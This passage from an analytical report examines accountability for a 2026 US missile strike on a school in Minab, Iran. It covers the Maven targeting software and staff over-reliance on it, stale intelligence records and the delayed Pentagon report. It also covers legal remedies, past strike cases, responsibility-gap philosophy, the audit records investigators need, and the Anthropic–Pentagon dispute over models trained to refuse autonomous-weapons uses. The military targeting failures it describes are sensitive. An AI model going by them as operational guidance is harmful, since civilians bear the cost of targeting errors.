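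Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. Palantir's position is compatible with the investigators' reported finding, because Maven could have met its specification while staff relied on it for a check the specification didn't include. Validation with real users could have exposed such reliance, which verification against the specification would have missed.

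If CNN's account is right and the databases already marked old records, either Maven didn't pass the marks on to its users, or it did and people ignored them. Both could be true, since the commanders who bypassed the warnings may not have been the staff who used Maven. None of the public accounts settles this. Engineers could find out by loading a record marked as old and seeing what appears on a planner's screen.

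Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former officials blame people, and adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. In March, officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but they were discussing preliminary results, six months before Bloomberg described the finding of over-reliance. The disagreement is partly about words, because relying on software for a check it doesn't perform is both a human mistake and a problem with how the software is used.

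The available reporting does not show that AI chose the school by itself. The wrong classification was older than Maven, and Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, says the school had been on a target list for years. Maven may still have made the strike more likely by recommending the site for the first day or by making it easier to approve so many targets at once. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Investigators could test Maven's influence by rerunning the February data twice, once with the site's label corrected and once with the old label but without Maven's ranking, and giving both resulting target lists to new reviewers.

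According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military classification stayed high as the target passed through intelligence, imagery, legal and command reviews. Five independent reviews that each caught half of classification errors would together miss only about 3%. Reviews that all accept the same label provide far less protection, however many people take part.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automated check was feasible, but it doesn't show how reliable the check is. To judge that, testers would need to know how many obsolete records it misses and how many sound ones it flags. Otherwise, staff may rely on the new check as uncritically as some of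 them relied on the old software.

### The missiles and the assessment

Satellite images from after the attack show precise hits on the school and at least six Guard buildings, according to a New York Times analysis carried by TribLive. Bryant called them "picture perfect" strikes. Analysts also identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. This is good evidence that the missiles went where planners sent them. A less accurate missile might have missed the school, and more live firings would not have exposed the error.

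The last chance to stop the attack was a fresh look at the site before launch or while the missiles were in the air. An image from that morning might have shown children or waiting parents. It isn't publicly known whether any sensor was covering the site, or whether anyone could have diverted the missiles in time. Keeping a drone over each of 1,000 targets would have been impractical, but planners could have reserved drones for buildings with old records and people nearby.

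Officials cited by Bloomberg said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two phases of battle damage assessment within a week. The third phase, a fuller review that the DIA normally carries out, had not begun by early July. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it, because an independent body needed to examine agencies that might have contributed to the error. That is a reasonable argument for not having the DIA judge its own data.

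But Cohen's sources also said that Centcom had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information. US forces hit about 12,000 more targets in the following five weeks. The Pentagon could have sent a short warning about old records and unconnected databases without deciding who was at fault. Whether it did so privately is unknown.

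### The UN findings and the unpublished report

In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. The 18-page report also covers a strike on the same day in Lamerd, where tungsten pellets hit a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people, according to the Hindustan Times. Because the mission published its findings under its own name, they are easier to challenge than anonymous accounts, but they can't replace the Pentagon's records of who approved the target and what they saw. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the White House dismissed the findings and said only Iran had committed war crimes.

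Cooper had appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead the American investigation. The general submitted the results in April, and Centcom then kept them under review. An official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible, and in July that people might never be able to say what happened. After the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon acknowledged its mistake in less than a month.

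Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on 13 July, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that more than two dozen Democratic senators had demanded an unclassified account within a week. Later that month Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the list and who still had to sign off on the report. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, has also said Congress needs more information. In October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote again.

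The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that month that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. By early December the Pentagon had apparently still not released it. The House's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final version to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days wouldn't begin while the Pentagon continued to describe the investigation as ongoing.

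## Who answers for a failure at each stage

If the Pentagon ever publishes its Minab report, it may well attribute the strike to an out-of-date record, but that wouldn't settle who answers for it. An analyst's note never reached the target database, nobody had connected that database to the system holding the note, and officers approved the target. The people involved at each step may all have helped cause the deaths, but a person breached a duty only if preventing the failure was their job and they could have done it. Someone must then prove the breach, and the victims need a court or government willing to act.

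For American forces, the duties and remedies look roughly like this:

| Failure | Who had the duty to prevent it | Evidence that would prove a breach | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The agency that owns the record, and the staff who had to check it | Review dates, newer images that nobody used, ignored warnings | Reprimand or dereliction charge; payment by the state |
| Faulty model | The developer, and the officials who accepted the model | Test scores by target type, the contract, flaws the developer knew about and kept quiet | Withdrawal of the model; contract penalties; occasionally a civil claim |
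| Untested connection | The offices that run the two systems, and the commander who joined them | A test plan that omits the connection, or a failed test with no repair | Usually administrative action and a new test |
| Breached network | The official who accepted the risk, the network's defenders and the supplier | Access logs, risk memos, lists of unrepaired flaws | Discipline; contract claims; prosecution of the intruder |
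| Hurried approval | The approving officer, and whoever set the pace | Time spent on each target, images opened, warnings bypassed | Discipline; criminal charges in serious cases |
| Misread damage | The analysts, and the headquarters that closed the case | Original images, confidence ratings, contrary reports from the site | Corrected record; payment to victims; discipline for a false report |

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the failure is in an untested connection between systems, because each office can show that its own system passed. When approvals are hurried, the wrong person may be blamed. The log may record that an officer approved a target in four seconds, but not that a general had demanded 1,000 decisions an hour.

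### Discipline and criminal charges

American commanders can reprimand, retrain or remove people without a trial, and poor judgment is often reason enough. To convict someone of dereliction of duty, a court-martial must find that the accused knew or should have known of a duty and failed to perform it, and carelessness can be enough. Involuntary manslaughter usually requires more than ordinary carelessness, such as disregarding a danger to life that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

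War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent. An officer who believed the Minab school was a barracks would have intended to attack a military target, not civilians.

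Some international judges have also accepted recklessness, meaning the accused knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. An officer who never noticed the warning on an old record may have been negligent. One who saw the warning and approved the target without a check may have been reckless, while one who approved it knowing the building was a school intended to attack a school. A log of what was on the officer's screen could help prosecutors tell these cases apart.

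Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires an underlying crime, so it doesn't apply if the subordinates made an honest mistake. It also fits autonomous weapons badly, because a drone can't commit a crime. The commander can still be directly guilty of a crime, for instance by sending a drone into a crowded town knowing it can't recognise civilians.

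### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. A claimant must show that the state broke one of its obligations, such as the duty to take feasible precautions before an attack, but doesn't have to identify the guilty officer. A state that broke an obligation owes reparation, which can include compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong. If an accident happens despite every feasible precaution, the state may not have broken any rule.

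Enforcement depends heavily on states' consent. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner which the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians among the 290 dead, without admitting legal liability. Iran had relied partly on aviation treaties, which wouldn't cover a strike on a school.

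The American military can also make condolence payments, which are voluntary and are not an admission of fault. A 2019 law capped them at $3 million a year. The Flight 655 settlement averaged about $250,000 per victim. At that rate, the families of the 157 victims Airwars named at Minab would receive about $39 million, about 13 times the annual cap.

### Koohi v. United States

Relatives of some of the Flight 655 victims also sued in American courts, accusing the Navy of negligence and the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system of defective design. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them on both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

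The judges rejected the government's argument that courts can't review military decisions. But nobody can sue the US government without its consent, and the law that gives this consent for many injury claims excludes those arising from combat "during time of war". Although Congress hadn't declared war on Iran in 1988, the judges decided that a "time of war" exists whenever the executive deliberately sends American forces into a series of significant hostile encounters with another country's military. The 2026 campaign against Iran would almost certainly qualify.

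The exclusion applies no matter how badly the military behaved. According to the Ninth Circuit, it made no difference whether the missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb", and the suit would have failed even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately. The judges reasoned that Congress didn't want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle.

The manufacturers had no immunity of their own, but the court held that the combat exclusion blocked the claims against them as well. The relatives therefore never got a trial on whether the Aegis displays were badly designed.

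The U.S. Supreme Court has since weakened the contractors' protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative employed on an American base in Afghanistan set off a bomb that disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier. Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor, the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court revived it 6–3, reasoning that the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he was suing over.

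A 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch gave equipment makers a separate defence. It protects them from design claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers it knew about. Suppose the Army orders planning software that must mark every record older than five years, and an update removes the marks without the Army's approval. Victims could argue that the company had departed from the Army's specifications. If the Army had asked for the marks to be hidden, and the company had warned against it, the company would probably be protected.

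It is unclear how much of Koohi still applies to contractors. A court could still treat a suit over a missile strike as a challenge to the military's decision to fire. The three dissenters in Hencely's case warned that such suits would lead judges and juries to second-guess decisions in a war zone and could require sensitive documents as evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could restore broader protection by law.

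Foreign victims would also struggle to prove their case. Hencely had an Army report that named the contractor and described its failures. The Minab families have no official report, and the Pentagon holds the records that might show whether any company was at fault.

### Kunduz, Kabul and earlier cases

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. According to the military's investigation, the crew had the correct coordinates for a different building, but the aircraft's sensors pointed them to an open field. They looked for a large building that matched the description they had been given and chose the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched those of a hospital on the no-strike list.

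The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. It suspended one officer from command and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command, said some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that this wasn't a war crime because they hadn't intended to hit a hospital.

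In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law, although video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. That December the Pentagon said nobody would be punished.

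| Incident | Deaths | Outcome for personnel | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | 290 | No punishment | $61.8 million to the Iranian families |
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six | $4.5 million to the bereaved and injured |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 42 | 16 disciplined, no criminal charges | About $6,000 for each death |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | 10 | No punishment | Offer of condolence payments and help with relocation |

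The Kunduz death payments total about $250,000, roughly what the Flight 655 settlement paid per victim. The size of the payment seems to have depended more on whether a foreign government pressed the claim than on how serious the mistake was, though four cases are too few to establish a rule.

The Kabul decision is defensible if the only issue is whether to punish individuals, since people under pressure can make a terrible mistake without committing an offence. It would be much harder to defend if nobody then had to fix what allowed the mistake.

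### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think machines will make such cases much more common. Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can understand and control what it does. A machine that learns in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias argues that if it then hurts someone, it would be unjust to blame either of them, even though it seems that somebody should answer for the wrong done to the victim.

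In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes. He considers three candidates for that responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills. The designers may have warned the military about the weapon's limits, and they didn't choose its targets. The commander sent the weapon out, but blaming the commander for the weapon's choices is unfair if it really makes its own. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

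The argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning after approval. A recogniser with fixed parameters is more predictable. Its commander can't know which vehicle it will misidentify, but may know from tests that it misidentifies about one in 20. An artillery officer likewise can't predict which shell will fall short. Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a weapon chooses its own targets. But commanders who know the error rate and who lives in the area can fairly be blamed for taking too great a risk.

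Other writers have proposed ways to close the gap. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest that a senior person should accept responsibility before the weapon goes into use. Marcus Schulzke (2013) would divide it among the developers, commanders and political leaders who shape what the weapon can do. Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, wants states to pay for serious harm their autonomous weapons cause, even if no one was at fault.

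### When everyone followed procedure

Suppose officials approve a drone that hunts launchers after tests show that about one attack in 1,000 hits the wrong target. Its developers disclose every flaw they know of. The commander studies the valley, finds no civilians and limits the mission to two hours of clear weather. A minibus with long pipes on its roof then takes a wrong turn into the valley, and the drone attacks it, killing nine people.

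If a general had accepted responsibility beforehand, the families and the public would know who had to explain the attack, and that general could ground the drone. Imprisoning the general would still be unjust, because accepting responsibility in advance doesn't make someone guilty when they did nothing a careful officer would have avoided.

Sharing responsibility works better when several people have each made small mistakes, as they did before the USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. In the minibus case, nobody made a mistake. Dividing responsibility among 50 people could also leave each with so little that nobody acts.

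State liability deals with this case best, because the families would be paid without having to prove fault. But it might not change the military's behaviour much, because a government might treat the payments as a running cost. At $250,000 per victim, compensation for the nine deaths would total $2.25 million. Over 1,000 attacks, that is $2,250 per attack, which is small compared with the price of most guided missiles.

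State payment and a named official who must explain and correct the failure would therefore meet most of the victims' reasonable demands. Nobody would be punished, which is appropriate if nobody did anything wrong.

In real cases, responsibility is rarely easy to assign. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 followed their rules of engagement, but nobody had fixed an identification system that exercises had shown to be weak. When everyone directly involved in a strike followed procedure, investigators should look at who wrote the procedure, who knew it was failing and who accepted the error rate.

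### The records investigators need

None of these routes works without records. For each strike, including those that seem to have gone well, the force should keep:

- the data as they stood at the time, including the target's label, the age of the record, any warnings on it and the images behind it
- the exact versions of the models and other software, with their settings
- every recommendation, including the confidence score, the rank, and the alternatives that staff saw or rejected
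- every edit to an identity, a coordinate or a no-strike entry, with the name of the person or program that made it
- every approval, with the time, the officer's authority, what was on the screen and which images the officer opened
- the damage reports, including early versions, outside allegations and later corrections

Old versions of the database records matter because staff will correct the database after a bad strike. If the system keeps only the current version, investigators will find a school correctly labelled as a school and no record of what the planners saw.

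Engineers can make tampering easier to detect by storing in each log entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to recalculate all the later ones, and an independent office with its own copy would notice the difference. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, since at 10 gigabytes per strike, the 13,000 targets of Operation Epic Fury would need 130 terabytes, or a handful of large hard drives.

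A force can test its records before it needs them by picking 20 past strikes at random and asking people who weren't involved to reconstruct who knew what, and when. If they can't reconstruct five of the 20, an investigation after a disaster will probably find similar gaps in the records.

Investigators can't tell from logs whether an officer was studying an open image, so they still need to interview more than a handful of people soon after the strike.

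### The inspector general's review of civilian protection

The Pentagon had begun to build part of this record-keeping under its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. The plan's 133 actions, grouped under 11 objectives, included creating a platform to store reports of civilian harm in a standard format. The plan also called for red teams to challenge target identifications before a strike.

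The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four by February 2025. None was complete when the plan's final phase ended that September. Hiring was slow from the start, and the steering committee didn't assign responsibility for individual actions until December 2024.

In February 2025 senior officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped. The Army halted funding for the data platform and for red-team instructors, the steering committee no longer met, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence lost many of its staff and leaders. An official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March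 2025.

Federal law still requires both the centre and a policy on civilian casualties. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department may not be complying with that policy because it lacks many of the people and tools it needs. The missing platform alone was meant to serve three of the centre's nine purposes set by law. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leadership, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times (2026).

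The Pentagon disputes parts of this. The Joint Staff said the department continues to meet its legal requirements, but the inspector general found that it offered no new evidence to support its objections. The under secretary for policy said reviews were under way and rejected the call for a plan to ensure compliance. The recommendations therefore remained unresolved.

Military officials told the inspector general that the cuts increase the risk of civilian deaths and failed strikes, and that misidentified targets waste munitions. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration. The commander of the Iran war said that the United States had no way to corroborate some reports of strikes, according to The Intercept (2026). If so, many families can't get even an official finding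 that an American weapon killed their relatives.

### What developers owe: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers often know better than their customers where a model fails. They can warn the buyer, forbid certain uses in the contract or train the model to refuse them. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had a long dispute over how far developers may go with such measures.

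Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use". On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

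Anthropic argued that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that supplying them for this purpose would endanger troops and civilians. It supported partially autonomous weapons and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. It also said the Pentagon hadn't taken up its offer of joint research on reliability.

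The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful missions the military may carry out. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes Hegseth as writing that troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The Pentagon's position also reflects a practical worry. A commander who builds a plan around a model needs to know that it won't refuse halfway through, or change after an update the supplier chose to make.

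Two courts reached different results on designations of Anthropic made under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one unlawful, writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The law in her case requires a threat of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

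ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The dissenting judge warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforces a restriction it dislikes, even a lawful one applied in good faith. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in October and said the ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards.

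The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely, citing three earlier cases in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

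Anthropic and the Pentagon are partly arguing about different things. Testers could check Anthropic's claim about reliability by measuring how often a frontier model selects the wrong target, but neither side appears to have published such figures. Better error rates wouldn't settle the Pentagon's claim, which is about who decides. The Pentagon can point to its own testing rules, but those set no maximum failure rate, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. A supplier's refusal may therefore be one of the few checks that officials can't waive.

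The rulings may also make it commercially safest for developers to warn the military in writing about a function's known dangers but leave it switched on. The warning strengthens a company's defence against later lawsuits, whereas a company that trains its model to refuse the dangerous task risks exclusion. The state would still answer under international law for any unlawful strike that followed.

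### The UN decision of November 2026

Campaigners want international rules partly because they fear that autonomous weapons will leave nobody accountable. Before a November conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for one year of negotiations on a binding agreement that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The conference brought together the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

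On 21 November, states agreed on a process that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The agreement commits states to that process but doesn't oblige them to stop using any weapon, meet a testing standard, keep records or compensate victims.

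The text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The convention works by consensus, so a few determined states have a good chance of blocking binding rules again in two years.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN vote the month before. Even a binding treaty might not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, because the experts' mandate concerns weapons that select and attack targets themselves, whereas people approved the target at Minab.
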